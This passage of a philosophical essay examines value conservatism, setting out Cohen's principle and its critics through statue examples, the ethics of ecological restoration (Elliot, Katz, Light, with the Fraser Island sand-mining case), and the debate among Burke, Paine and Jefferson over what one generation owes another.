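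A better experiment might compare mugs with things that seem worth preserving for their own sake, but it would not settle whether favouring existing things is rational. Suppose owners of old paintings were much more reluctant to sell than owners of mugs, even after the experimenters had allowed for the difference in price. Conservatives would say the owners were responding to the paintings' value, while sceptics would say people are more biased about things they feel strongly about. To decide between them, we would already need to know whether there is a reason to keep the paintings.

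The same difficulty arises with one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's real examples. The West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine, and offered to rebuild it in a similar valley nearby. Planners suggested scores of layouts, but the residents chose one much like the old town's winding layout, which had developed over centuries without design. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as status quo bias, since a modern plan would probably have been more efficient. But the residents were about to lose every building they knew, and it doesn't seem foolish to want to keep the shape of the streets.

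### The verdict changes

Bader's objection would apply even if we could trust our intuitions completely. Suppose a town has a statue *x* worth 10 and could replace it with either *y*, worth 12, or *z*, worth 14. Let Δ be 3 for every statue that exists.

Replacing *x* with *y* would gain only 2, which is less than 3, so the town shouldn't do it. Replacing *x* with *z* would gain 4, so the town should do that. But suppose the council mistakenly chooses *y*. Now *y* exists and receives the extra 3. Replacing *y* with *z* would gain only 2, so the town should keep *y*.

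| Statue that exists | *x* counts as | *y* counts as | *z* counts as | What the town should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 13 | 12 | 14 | Replace *x* with *z* |
| *y* | destroyed | 15 | 14 | Keep *y* |

Choosing *y* was the worst of the three options, but once the council has chosen it, the rule implies that there is no longer a mistake to correct. The town ends up with a statue worth 12 when it could have one worth 14, because the rule that should have led the council to *z* now prevents it from switching to *z*.

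The verdict on the exchange also changes once it has happened. Beforehand, the town would lose a statue that counts as 13 and gain one that counts as 12, so the exchange looks bad. Afterwards, the new statue counts as 15, so the exchange looks good, and councillors who were right to vote against it should now be pleased that they lost.

Cohen could say that the extra value of *y* shouldn't influence the decision, because *y* would have that value only if the council chose it. Bader replies that even if this is a reason to leave the extra 3 out of the sum before the choice, there is no reason to leave it out afterwards, when *y* exists just as *x* once did.

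In another of Bader's cases, a statue *x* is certain to perish, and the town can choose only whether *y* or *z* replaces it. As Bader reads Cohen, the town would have no conservative reason for regret if *y* were certain to replace *x*, or if *z* were. It would be strange if the town had such a reason only because it hadn't yet decided between them. But if it has no such reason, it doesn't matter which statue the town gets, only that some statue will stand in the square, which is an odd result for a view about the value of *particular* things.

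A fixed bonus also distorts choices between things that already exist. Suppose a museum is on fire and we can save either a painting worth 12 or five sketches worth 2 each, 10 in all. If each existing work receives an extra 3, the painting counts as 15 and the sketches as 25, so we should save the sketches even though they are worth less. As Bader points out, if the bonus instead rises faster than a thing's value, we may have to save a few masterpieces over many lesser works with a greater total value. A bonus in fixed proportion to value, like Quigley's multiplier of 1.2, avoids both results, but the verdict about *y* and *z* can still change in other cases.

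### A cost of destruction

A conservative could avoid part of the problem by treating the 3 as a penalty for destroying something rather than a bonus for existing. Keeping *x* then gives the town 10. Replacing it with *y* gives 12 − 3 = 9, and replacing it with *z* gives 14 − 3 = 11, so the town should still choose *z*. If the council chooses *y* by mistake, the result remains 9, still below the original 10, so the councillors who opposed the exchange have no reason to change their minds.

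The town still shouldn't go on to replace *y* with *z*, because it would then have destroyed two statues, and 14 − 3 − 3 is only 8. But this no longer looks like a contradiction, because going from *x* to *z* by way of *y* destroys an extra statue and is therefore worse than going there directly.

The conservative then has to say how long the loss lasts. *Against Conservatism About Value* distinguishes "one-shot" conservatism, on which a replacement is bad only at the moment it happens, from "long-term" conservatism, on which it is bad for as long as the original would have lasted. Suppose the scores measure how much value a statue provides each year, so that *y* provides 2 more than *x* every year. On the one-shot view, *y* makes up for the single loss of 3 in eighteen months, so conservatism would protect hardly anything from a lasting improvement. On the long-term view, the town loses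 3 every year that *x* would have stood, so *y* may never make up for it. But these losses accumulate, so a city that has been rebuilt many times could be in a terrible state because it lost fine buildings that nobody remembers, even if everyone admires its current ones.

### Bad things

Bader shows that it would be disastrous to match a bias in favour of existing good things with a bias against existing bad ones, because we could then end up replacing bad things with worse ones. Suppose a town has an ugly building worth −10, and a bias of 3 against whatever exists makes it count as −13. A developer offers to replace it with one worth −12. The new building is worse by 2, but the bias doesn't apply to it because it doesn't exist yet, so replacing the old one looks like an improvement of 1.

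Once the second building exists, it counts as −15. The developer offers another worth −14, which again looks like an improvement of 1. If this continues for ten exchanges, the town will end up with a building worth −30, having believed at every step that things were getting better.

The town could also go through a cycle of replacements. It would replace the building worth −10 with the one worth −12, and then gladly pay to replace that with another worth −10. The bias in favour of good things can't cause such a cycle, because it permits only exchanges that increase value by more than 3.

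This is a good reason to avoid the bias against bad things, but it doesn't explain why Cohen's reason applies only to good ones. He could say that loyalty has no true opposite. People sometimes accept a worse ruler because they are desperate to be rid of one they hate, but we don't usually think the hated ruler's faults make this a good exchange. That seems right, although it is easier to explain if the reason to preserve something is a form of loyalty than if it is an extra 3 points of value.

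### Preferences that depend on where we start

It would be irrational to prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *x* at the same time, but Nebel points out that conservatives needn't do this. They can have what Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called reference-dependent preferences, which vary with a person's starting point. They prefer *x* to *y* while *x* exists, and *y* to *x* while *y* exists.

Preferences for what already exists may seem too convenient. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes Erin, who spends years trying to become a great dancer, fails, and takes up painting. To avoid frustration, she trains herself to prefer a painter's life, and then succeeds as a painter. Dorsey doubts that her new preference makes painting better for her, because which life is better shouldn't depend on which she is more likely to get. Nebel thinks this principle is too strong. Whether the United States would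 be better off with metric units depends partly on the units it uses now, because switching would be expensive.

Nebel agrees that we shouldn't trust every preference that people develop to cope with their situation. A woman whose husband dominates her may come to prefer being dominated, but she still has good reason not to want it. Her preference is flawed because of what she wants, not because it favours the status quo.

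Nebel also suggests, more tentatively, that we may need a starting point to make any decision. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If so, we may be unable to rank all the options from best to worst. But we could still ask how much each would improve on the status quo, as an employer might ask how much each applicant would improve on leaving a job unfilled. This argument wouldn't apply to the three statues, because their values of 10, 12 and 14 are easy to rank.

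With reference-dependent preferences, the town doesn't contradict itself at any one time, but it still has the change of heart that worried Bader. If the town prefers *y* whenever *y* exists, it will be glad of the exchange afterwards, even though it was right to oppose it beforehand.

### Respect for what exists

Bader suspects that the trouble comes from treating the reason to preserve something as extra value. Adding 3 to a statue's score raises the value a replacement must have, but we would still be treating the statue as a container for value. Bader suggests saying instead that existing things have a status we ought to respect.

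On this view, *y* is worth 12 both before and after the council chooses it. The council owed *y* nothing before it existed, but now has reason to respect it. Suppose the family with the arthritic dog had exchanged it for a livelier puppy. Exchanging the puppy for an even livelier one wouldn't make amends. They should keep the puppy and still regret giving up the dog. Similarly, the town can have a good reason to keep *y* without being glad that it destroyed *x*.

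Respect also helps explain the other cases. We don't owe respect to an ugly building, but it doesn't follow that we should accept a worse one to get rid of it. And if one statue is certain to replace another, we can still mourn the old one, because the respect we owe the new one doesn't cancel the respect we owed the old one.

Cohen preferred the language of value partly because we may have to rescue valuable things and choose between them. But respect for people sometimes requires us to rescue them too, and we can respect two people while recognising that one needs our help more. The town would still have to decide whether a gain of 4 outweighs the respect it owes to *x*, and the idea of respect doesn't provide a number. Cohen would also have to give up his hope that consequentialists could accept his view, at least those who think the only proper response to value is to promote it.

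## Can a destroyed or damaged thing be restored?

On Bader's idea of respect, a town that wrongly melts its statue should keep the new one and continue to regret losing the old one. But people can sometimes undo a loss. A college can reverse its reforms, a scholar may find a lost book, and a mining company can replant the forest it cleared. Value conservatives then have to decide whether to be loyal to the thing that exists now or to the thing it replaced. They also need to know whether the restored thing is the same one they lost.

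### Does loyalty pass to the replacement?

Cohen's principle protects valuable things that exist, so once a thing has been replaced, the principle favours keeping the replacement. Suppose the town has melted its old statue, worth 100, to make one worth 105, and that Δ is 10 for either statue. A magician offers to turn the new statue back into the old one. The new statue counts as 115 because it exists, while the old one counts as only 100. A follower of Cohen would therefore refuse the offer by a margin of 15, compared with 5 for a maximiser.

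Nebel thinks this is the wrong result for a conservative. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Suppose we found a forgery of it by the medieval philosopher Averroes, valuable in its own right, and could exchange it for Aristotle's original. Existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the forgery and none to recover the original, though our loyalty surely belongs to Aristotle's book. Nebel also imagines that All Souls accepts outside funding, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the fellows could reverse all this the next day, Cohen would surely want them to, but his principle gives them a reason only to preserve the college as it has become.

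According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view favours a newly created thing over restoring an old one. He regarded this as a shortcoming and suggested that personal value might make up for it.

Quigley agrees with Nebel about the problem but thinks the examples are badly chosen. A Christian rock label is presumably worth less than the old All Souls, so a maximiser would also reverse the changes. Quigley proposes a better test, in which the reforms make the college very slightly *more* valuable and Cohen can press a button that reverses them. Quigley thinks a conservative should want to press it, but allows that someone committed to existential conservatism could disagree.

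Nebel's own principle doesn't clearly recommend pressing the button. Being restored might be good for the old college, but the new one may also be worth caring about for its own sake, which would give us some reason not to destroy it. Nebel says the right choice depends on the case, and that some things may be "better off dead or forgotten". Quigley objects that when the two colleges are equally valuable, the principle seems to favour the new one, because the old one has already suffered its harm and the new one hasn't. Nebel could reply that an interrupted life is better for the old college than one that simply ends, but restoring it would cut short the new college's life, so this reply gives us no reason to prefer the old one.

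The answer is clearer if the reason to restore something depends on people's attachment to it. The day after the reforms, the fellows are still attached to the old college and nobody is attached to the new one, so they should press the button. Thirty years later, most of the fellows will have known only the reformed college, and the balance of attachment will have shifted towards it. On Quigley's view, the reason to restore something remains after it is destroyed, but fades as people's attachment fades. Nebel had sketched the same pattern, and thought it implausible that we should stay loyal for ever to what we first valued.

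This fits how people feel about colleges, although it also means that reformers whose changes last a generation will face much weaker reasons to undo them. It fits the lost book of the *Poetics* less well, because nobody has been familiar with that book for many centuries, yet the wish to recover it remains strong. Quigley points out that we can become familiar with vanished things by learning about them in detail, but we know rather little about this one. Perhaps we think that a book by Aristotle would be more valuable to have, in which case a maximiser would want it back too.

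What counts as getting something back also depends on the kind of thing it is. Any accurate copy of the second book would give us Aristotle's work again, and a college can resume its old rules and habits. But if a sculptor recast the town's old statue from a mould, many people would call the result a replica, even if it were made from the same bronze. The answer is less obvious for a forest.

### The mining company's promise

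In *Faking Nature*, Elliot (1982) considers a company that wants to dig up coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone agrees that the dunes are valuable apart from their usefulness. The company therefore promises to put them back afterwards, so that any loss will be temporary. Elliot calls the idea behind this promise the restoration thesis, which holds that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now.

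Such promises usually fail in practice, but Elliot supposes that this one succeeds so well that even a close inspection wouldn't reveal the mining. If the dunes were valuable only for their plants, animals and scenery, nobody would then have grounds for complaint. But Elliot argues that they are also valuable because of how they came to exist. Elliot uses "natural" to mean roughly "unmodified by human activity", which is a matter of degree. People value wild places partly because they are "representative of the world outside our dominion", and a place that engineers have rebuilt no longer represents that world.

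The argument relies on an analogy with art. Suppose the local council wants to lay sewer pipes where a sculpture stands in your garden. The sculpture is too fragile to move, so the council's engineer will destroy it and put an exact replica in its place. You might think the replica is better than nothing, but you would hardly accept it as full compensation. Someone who expects a painting by Vermeer will likewise be disappointed to receive a perfect copy. If a thief secretly swapped your Vermeer for the copy, you would have lost something valuable without knowing it.

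Elliot then describes John, who loves wilderness, in three situations. In the first, a machine gives John the experience of hiking through wild country. In the second, someone takes him blindfolded to a forest made of plastic. In the third, he walks through a real forest that people have restored after strip-mining, with the original species of trees and animals, and he believes nobody has ever disturbed it. The third is much better than the other two, but Elliot thinks John still gets less than he wants.

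Elliot's argument is not an argument for Cohen's principle, because a maximiser could accept as easily as a conservative that the restored dunes are worth less than the original ones, just as a maximiser can count a statue's history as part of its value. Elliot doesn't think the loss settles whether to mine, since other considerations may outweigh it. Elliot also doesn't oppose repairing damage people have already done. Turning a barren landscape into a richer one can be good, and so can cleaning a polluted river until fish can live in it again.

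An obvious weakness of the analogy with art is that a dune has no maker, whereas we care who painted a picture partly because it expresses the painter's skill and intentions. Elliot agrees that nature isn't art, but replies that in both cases our responses depend on what we know. Elliot had long admired a stand of mountain ash for its tall, straight, evenly spaced trees, then learned that people had planted it to replace a forest that had burnt down. The even spacing then looked different, and Elliot valued the trees less. This example shows that knowledge can change how we see a forest, but not that independence from human beings is worth as much as Elliot thinks. *Exploring philosophy* (2018), an Open University course on Elliot's article, asks why being independent of us should make anything valuable at all.

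### Is a restored landscape an artefact?

Eric Katz goes further in *The Big Lie* (1992), arguing that restorers produce a human artefact rather than an inferior sort of nature, and that the act of restoring is itself morally troubling. In his view, people who believe they can rebuild an ecosystem treat nature as something to master, with the same faith in technology that led to the damage. He compares restoration to putting furniture over a stain in a carpet. In a later remark that Hettinger (2015) quotes, he says that restored systems resemble nature but "are not authentic nature".

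The claim about artefacts depends on where nature's value comes from. In *The Call of the Wild* (1992), Katz holds that nature has value to the extent that human technology has not modified it. If that is right, every improvement people make to a damaged marsh also removes some of its value, even if the herons come back.

By 2002 Katz had conceded that repairing damaged ecosystems is "a better policy than letting blighted landscape remain as is". Light (2006) explains in *Ethics and Ecological Restoration* that Katz considered a blighted place no longer really natural, so people who work on it aren't necessarily dominating nature. Light replies that this reasoning should permit nearly all restoration, because hardly anyone tries to restore a place that isn't damaged. Katz still worried that a general policy of restoration would make people feel all-powerful and encourage them to develop more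 land, assuming they could always repair it later. This fear is reasonable, but it is about the effects of a policy, so we could only confirm it by studying how developers and voters behave.

Other critics dispute the charge of domination more directly. King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, describes restoration as collaboration with other species. Ladkin argues that restorers avoid domination if they work alongside nature as co-creators, aim for healthy land and a variety of life, are willing to learn from the land, and take account of what the land is already doing. A crew might meet these conditions by clearing a blocked channel and watching where the water goes, but it would not meet them by forcing the river into a course drawn in an office.

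### Repairs and forgeries

Andrew Light's main reply to Elliot is that restoring a landscape can be more like repairing a painting than forging one. In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light (1998) distinguishes malicious restorations, which people offer as an excuse for doing harm, from benevolent ones, which remedy past harm without excusing it. The mining company's promise is malicious in this sense. Volunteers who replant a valley that somebody else mined decades ago are doing the benevolent kind, and Light thinks Elliot's comparison with forgery shouldn't count against them.

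Light imagines a great painting in three panels. A road accident damages the middle panel, and a skilled restorer repairs it so that the painting looks whole again. Light argues that we value the painting as a whole, not panel by panel, and that the repaired panel still connects the other two. A restored patch of forest might likewise connect two wild areas and help both survive. If we judge the patch by its place in the larger ecosystem, it would be no more a fake than the repaired panel.

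The difference between malice and benevolence is more useful for judging people than for judging forests. Suppose a company replants a mined valley to keep the promise that won its permit, and volunteers plant identical saplings in another mined valley. The company's promise was a bad excuse for mining, but both young forests are related in the same way to the old forests they replace. If origin matters in the way Elliot thinks, both lack the value that the old forests had because of their origin.

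Light partly concedes this because of an argument by the philosopher Mark Sagoff about Michelangelo's *Pietà*. After a man attacked the statue in 1972, Vatican restorers reattached the broken pieces they could use and replaced the rest with new ones made from a plaster cast. Sagoff calls this an integral restoration because it adds new material, whereas a purist restoration only cleans a work and reattaches original pieces. He argued that the repaired *Pietà* had lost the value of an original, since it was now partly the restorers' work. Most ecological restorations also add new material, so Light accepts that even benevolent ones can't fully recover the value of the original.

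But some ecological work is closer to purist restoration. People can remove rubbish, stimulate microbes already in the soil to clean it, or pull out introduced plants so that native ones return. This work allows suppressed natural processes to resume instead of making a new landscape.

Unlike the *Pietà*, which can't regrow a broken nose, a damaged forest may seed itself, and after a few centuries every tree in it may have grown without human help. Elliot admits that there is less to complain about when a forest regenerates on its own, but says that the damage has still interrupted its continuity with the past. Yet volcanic eruptions and fires interrupt that continuity too, and we don't think less of the forests that grow up afterwards. Elliot must therefore be objecting to the fact that *people* caused the interruption. If naturalness is a matter of degree, as Elliot says, a replanted forest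 should also become more natural as the planters' influence fades.

Elliot defended the original article in several papers and returned to the question in a book, also called *Faking Nature*. In 2006, Light still counted both the article and the book among the most influential arguments that restoration doesn't bring nature back.

Light has since placed more weight on restoration's ability to repair people's relationship with nature, a benefit that doesn't depend on whether restored land is an artefact. At its height, the Chicago Wilderness project attracted 2,500 to 3,000 volunteers a year to help restore 17,000 acres of oak savannah. A survey of 306 of them found that they got the most satisfaction from doing something meaningful and from learning how nature works. Light adds that if several generations of a family tend the same site, the site can connect them as an heirloom does.

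If Light is right, volunteers who spend years planting a savannah become attached to the one they planted. This also bears on the puzzle about loyalty, because they might start out of loyalty to a landscape that vanished before they were born and end up with a reason to protect its replacement, whether or not it is authentic.

### Sand mining on two islands

Elliot's example of the mining company was based on a real dispute. Fraser Island, off the coast of Queensland, has dunes rich in heavy minerals. Onfray, in *Fraser Island sand mining*, reports that Queensland Titanium Mines began work there in January 1972, mostly along a 17-kilometre stretch of dunes behind the beach. According to FINIA's *The Impact of Sandmining on Fraser Island's Natural Integrity* (2015), the company mined about half of the roughly 200 hectares dug up before mining ended in 1976. A second company, Dillingham, mined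 the other half further inland, among taller forests.

The two sides disagreed about what the companies would have to bring back. Doug Anthony, Australia's deputy prime minister, suggested that mining could resume once the public knew more about the companies' work to restore the vegetation. The official inquiry into the island had heard overwhelming evidence that the vegetation would not recover on every site. It also held that even complete success would be irrelevant if the aim was to protect a natural area, because mining would destroy for ever the impression of "a wild, uncultivated island refuge".

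The companies couldn't have restored the dunes completely, since they took the minerals away to sell. The shape of the land was also hard to recover. FIDO, a group that campaigns to protect the island, says the dredge pushed sand out behind it, and the company then levelled the sand and sloped it up to meet the unmined ground. The old surface had included many parallel dunes, formed as the sea level changed long ago. Someone could bulldoze new ridges in the same places, but they would not be evidence of where the sea had been.

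Mining lasted much longer on nearby North Stradbroke Island, where it ended 70 years after becoming the main industry. Burgin (2020), in *Sand mining on North Stradbroke Island*, reports conversations with Indigenous people who have always lived there and with other long-term residents. The residents at first thought beach mining was harmless, because the tides repaired the scars and left the sand whiter. When the companies moved behind the beach and inland, their mining left failed plantings, introduced species and dunes of the wrong shape.

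The tides support Light's point that natural processes can do the restoring. Few people would call the beach a forgery because miners had once dug there. The inland dunes don't test Elliot's claim about perfect restoration, because nobody restored them perfectly. They do support Elliot's practical advice that environmentalists should first argue that restoration won't work, since this will persuade people whatever they think about origins. The Open University calls this a slightly odd turn in an article that has mostly assumed perfect restoration. It makes sense as a strategy, but an environmentalist who relies on it will have few arguments left if restoration techniques improve.

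Governments and companies sometimes use a looser version of the restoration thesis called biodiversity offsetting, in which a developer who destroys habitat pays to create, restore or protect habitat elsewhere. Suppose a company mined 200 hectares of dunes and paid for 200 hectares of similar dunes on another island, with the same number of species. If we care only that such species and habitats survive, the exchange might be fair. But the new dunes could not replace the particular ones that the islanders knew, and if the company had built them, Elliot would also object to their origin. Offering 300 hectares would not answer either objection, although the extra land might still justify the mining.

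### What a perfect copy lacks

How much authenticity matters depends on what people valued in the original. Elliot mentions an American creek that engineers moved to make way for a highway. They rebuilt about two kilometres of it with boulders, bends and natural vegetation, and added log structures to improve the fish habitat. An angler may prefer the new creek. Someone who loved the old one because water alone had cut its course has lost what they loved, even if the two look identical.

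On Elliot's view, the creek has lost value even if nobody ever learns of the change. Quigley's theory, by contrast, is mainly concerned with the pain of breaking attachments, which people don't feel if they don't know they have lost something. Cohen would presumably agree with Elliot, since he thought we owe loyalty to the statue itself and not to our belief that it is still there.

Even people who agree that authenticity matters may disagree about which past to restore. The Open University's course calls this the baseline problem. Landscapes and old buildings have changed many times, so it seems arbitrary to choose one moment and return them to it. The fellows of All Souls could close the record label and send the undergraduates away, but few would want to go back to a time before plumbing. Restoring a medieval church may mean tearing out a fine eighteenth-century gallery that has a history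 of its own, so conservatives again have to choose between keeping what exists and restoring the original.

Gradual repair avoids some of these difficulties. If carpenters replace one rotten plank of a ship each year, it remains the same ship, and most people would still say so when none of the original planks are left. A forest replaces its own trees in much the same way. So a thing can keep its identity without its original material, provided that enough of it remains at each stage for the new parts to join. A company that clears a forest and replants it a decade later breaks this continuity, even if it fells no more trees than would have died naturally over several centuries.

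Even gradual replacement can go too far, as Cohen thought it did for the man who kept replacing parts of his body. If foresters replaced each dying tree with a faster-growing species, the land would always have trees, but after a century the old forest would be gone.

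## What did Burke and Oakeshott say about inheritance between generations?

Edmund Burke, a British politician of the late eighteenth century, thought that a nation could outlast its citizens if enough of it remained at each stage, and compared its political system to "a permanent body composed of transitory parts". He wrote about crowns, churches and laws, which usually take more than one generation to build. He thought that anyone considering whether to replace these institutions had to take into account the dead who made them and the unborn who would inherit them, as well as their present worth. Michael Oakeshott, an English philosopher of the twentieth century, thought that people could be conservative without appealing to either the dead or the unborn.

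### Burke's quarrel with Richard Price

Burke published *Reflections on the Revolution in France* in November 1790, partly in reply to a sermon by the minister Richard Price. According to Francis Canavan's foreword to *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*, Price preached it in London on 4 November 1789, two days after the French National Assembly confiscated the estates of the Catholic Church. His audience was a club that celebrated the English Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament had replaced James II with William and Mary. Price claimed that this revolution had given the English people the right to choose their governors, dismiss them for misconduct and frame a government for themselves. Burke feared that this doctrine would bring a French revolution to Britain.

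Burke answered that the leaders of 1688 had claimed no such rights. In the Declaration of Right of 1689, Parliament submitted "themselves, their heirs and posterities for ever" to the new monarchs. He concluded that if the English had ever had a right to elect their kings, they had given it up on behalf of all their descendants.

This is one of Burke's weaker arguments. He notes that Parliament took the pledge from an act of Elizabeth I's reign, so it was partly a formula. The people who repeated it had also just replaced a king who had, in Burke's words, "a good title", though he calls the change a small and temporary deviation that necessity forced on them. He admits that it is hard to set limits to Parliament's bare power, but argues that Parliament was not *morally* competent to dissolve the constitution, just as a king may abdicate for himself but not for the monarchy.

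Burke describes English liberties as an "entailed inheritance". An entail passes land down a family and stops the current holder from selling it or leaving it to anyone else, though the holder can live on the estate, farm it and add to it. Burke likes the comparison because it "leaves acquisition free; but it secures what it acquires".

Burke also calls society a partnership. Partners who trade in pepper or tobacco can end their agreement whenever they like, but Burke thinks the state is a partnership in science, art and virtue. No single generation can achieve these aims, so the partnership includes the dead and the unborn as well as the living. It also has a religious basis for Burke, because he sees each state's contract as a clause in a greater one that joins the visible and invisible worlds.

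### Would Burke's arguments apply to a better replacement?

Burke gives at least three reasons to keep inherited institutions, often all in the same passage: they contain tested knowledge, each generation holds them in trust, and people should be loyal to what is their own. To tell these reasons apart, we can suppose, as we did for the statue, that a nation knows a new constitution would be better than its present one, even after accounting for all the disadvantages of changing.

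Burke makes the argument from knowledge when he calls the law "the collected reason of ages". A reformer who replaces it relies on one person's cleverness, whereas the old law reflects what many people learned from many cases. Burke defends hereditary monarchy similarly, saying that experience has shown no other way to preserve English liberties. But experience can also count against an institution, and several republics have since kept comparable liberties for generations. A long trial is also only evidence, and proof that the new constitution was better would outweigh it. Burke seems to accept something like this even about the established church. He says the English would want to see what was to replace it before giving it up, and adds, "We shall then form our judgment."

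A modern follower of Burke can reply that we never get such proof. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, argues that societies are so complex, and change so much along with their members, that our theories about them are always highly uncertain. People also tend to undervalue what they already have. O'Hara concludes that reformers should bear the burden of proof, and should make small and, where possible, reversible changes, checking the results of each before making the next. The political theorist Martin Beckstein objects that someone who would innovate freely if the uncertainty disappeared is not a true conservative. O'Hara answers that it never will disappear, but allows that innovation is less risky where things are already terrible, as in Syria in 2016. This is sensible advice about reform, but it assumes we never know that a change would be an improvement, so it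 doesn't tell us what to do if we did know.

The argument from trusteeship is harder to assess. Burke calls the living "temporary possessors and life-renters" who have no right to "commit waste on the inheritance". In law, waste is damage a tenant does to an estate at the expense of the next holder, such as felling all the timber.

Whether trustees may exchange what they hold for something better depends on the terms of the trust. A trustee who holds shares for a child should sell them if other shares are certain to do better. But if a grandmother leaves a painting to be handed down in her family, the trustee may have to keep it even if her grandchildren would be better off with the money. Burke's partnership could support either kind of trust. If the living hold the constitution for the benefit of the unborn, they should replace it if another would serve the unborn better. If they owe it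 to the dead to keep what the dead made, they might have to keep the constitution even then, but Burke would need to explain why the wishes of the dead should prevail over the interests of everyone who will live under it.

Trusteeship matters more when the living would gain at their successors' expense. Suppose a town could melt down its statue and sell the bronze to pay for a festival. A maximiser would approve if the festival gave the living even slightly more enjoyment than the statue would have given all later generations. Trustees would refuse because they have no right to use up the statue for their own benefit.

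Only loyalty clearly gives a reason to reject the better constitution. Burke says that the English have taken their laws "into the bosom of our family affections", and that reformers should approach the faults of the state "as to the wounds of a father". The comparison suggests that these faults are a reason to repair the state, not to replace it with a better one. This is close to what Cohen called personal valuing, since the constitution matters to the English partly because it is theirs. Burke also says that thinking of liberty as an inheritance is useful, because people who feel that their ancestors are watching will use their freedom with more restraint. If that were the only reason for loyalty, a constitution that produced more restraint would deserve more loyalty.

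### Repairing the castle

Burke wrote that a state "without the means of some change" has no means of conserving itself, and might even lose the part of its constitution that it most wants to keep. But he thought reformers should change only the faulty part and fit the repair to what remains. He believed Parliament had done this in 1689, when it altered the line of succession but kept the monarchy hereditary.

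Burke thought the French could have done the same. Their old constitution had fallen into disrepair, but he compared it to a castle that still had all its foundations and some of its walls. If they found their recent ancestors unimpressive, they could have looked back to earlier ones. So he would preserve an inheritance that was still in use, but he would also restore one that had lapsed, which Cohen's principle does not support.

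These limits on reform make it hard to say when an institution has changed too much. Parliament moved some way from a strict rule of inheritance when it named Sophia of Hanover, a foreign princess, to succeed to the throne. Burke saw continuity because Sophia was a granddaughter of James I, but Price could as easily have seen Parliament choosing a ruler.

### Paine and the rights of the living

Thomas Paine replied to Burke in 1791 with *The Rights of Man*. He accepts that the Parliament of 1688 could settle the government for itself and the people it represented, but denies that it could bind anyone who came later. He argues that no generation owns the next, just as "man has no property in man". He calls "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies.

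Paine supports this with a comparison to individual rights. English law didn't let parents control their children after the age of twenty-one, so it would be strange if Parliament could control people for ever. The English also held that nobody should take their money without their consent, yet the unborn could not have consented to give up their freedom. James II had lost his throne for assuming powers that nobody had given him, and Paine accuses the Parliament that expelled him of assuming such powers over posterity. Besides, if people in 1688 had the right to settle their own government, people in 1791 must have it too.

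Paine isn't entirely fair to Burke. He attacks Parliament for trying to control posterity "to the end of time", but in the *Reflections* those words are Burke's own addition to a quotation from a later act. Paine also takes Burke to mean that nobody has the power to change the settlement, when Burke meant that nobody had the moral right to. Paine's objection still applies, though, because he denies the moral claim as well.

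Paine rejects the claim that the living owe it to the dead to leave their arrangements alone. He accepts that old laws remain in force, because the living could repeal them and haven't, which he counts as consent. An English person could therefore accept Paine's argument in *The Rights of Man* and still want to keep Magna Carta. Paine's argument doesn't count against Cohen's view either, since Cohen gives the living a reason to keep valuable things without requiring them to obey the dead.

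Paine's principle that every generation must be as free to act for itself as those before it even supports part of what Burke says about trustees. If a generation uses up the forests and leaves only debts, its successors will be free in law but able to do very little. If they are to be as free as their ancestors, the living mustn't leave them what Burke calls "a ruin instead of an habitation". Paine doesn't discuss this duty, and he makes it harder to explain when he calls the dead and the unborn "two nonentities" between whom no obligation can exist. His argument works better if he means only that the dead can't command the unborn.

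### How Jefferson arrived at nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson had already gone further than Paine. He wrote the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* in Paris on 6 September 1789, more than a year before Burke's book appeared. In it he asks whether one generation has a right to bind another. He starts from a principle he considers self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a thing and enjoy what it produces without damaging it. Sloan (1993) notes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that writers on natural law had insisted on something similar since at least the seventeenth century. Jefferson was unusual in trying to calculate how long a generation's authority lasts.

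Jefferson argues that when landowners die, their land returns to society, which decides who has it next. If landowners could leave unlimited debts on their land, they could use up its produce for generations to come, and the earth would belong to the dead. He thinks the same is true of a whole generation, because a society can have no more rights than its members have together.

He first imagines that everyone in a generation is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. Each generation would then hold the earth for 34 years and hand it on free of debt. At 21 its members could borrow for up to 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one.

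Real generations overlap, so Jefferson needs another way to decide when a generation's authority ends. Since a majority of adults can bind a society, he says that their decision should lapse when most of the people who were adults at the time have died. He calculates how long this takes from the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths. If that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table, the society would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of the adults alive on any given day would die within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds up to 19 years.

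Jefferson applies the limit to public debts, laws and constitutions. Liberty Fund's *Thomas Jefferson on whether the American Constitution is binding* quotes his conclusion that enforcing a constitution beyond that limit is "an act of force and not of right".

The nineteen-year figure depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and births stayed constant, the same method would give 29½ years. Anyone who turned 21 the day after a vote would also have to obey a law they had never approved, and would have to do so until they were 40. If the objection to old laws is that people didn't consent to them, nineteen years is too long for these people. If consent can be tacit, as Paine thought, it isn't clear why laws need to expire at all.

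Jefferson anticipated the suggestion that a power to repeal laws would be enough. He replied that it would be enough only if the majority could always get its way, which no government ensures. Representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures, and bribery corrupts them, so a bad law can survive even when most people oppose it. This is a good answer to Paine's claim that failing to repeal a law amounts to consent. But the same obstacles could stop people from renewing a good law, which Jefferson would let lapse unless enough people voted for it again. Burke would keep a law unless somebody made a strong enough case against it.

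James Madison thought Jefferson's plan impractical. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he also replied that the improvements made by the dead, including the Constitution, create a debt for the living who benefit from them. This argument is strongest against Jefferson's limit on public borrowing. If one generation borrows to win a war of independence, it seems fair for later citizens to help repay the loan. It is less clear how they could owe obedience to a constitution in return for its benefits, particularly once they know of a better one, because they can be grateful to the people who wrote it without having to keep it.

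### Oakeshott and the familiar present

Oakeshott's 1956 essay *On Being Conservative* describes a disposition to enjoy what is available and not to look for something else. In a passage quoted in *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative*, he says that conservatives value the present because it is familiar, not because it is connected with a remote past or more admirable than the alternatives. Their attitude to it is "Stay with me because I am attached to you."

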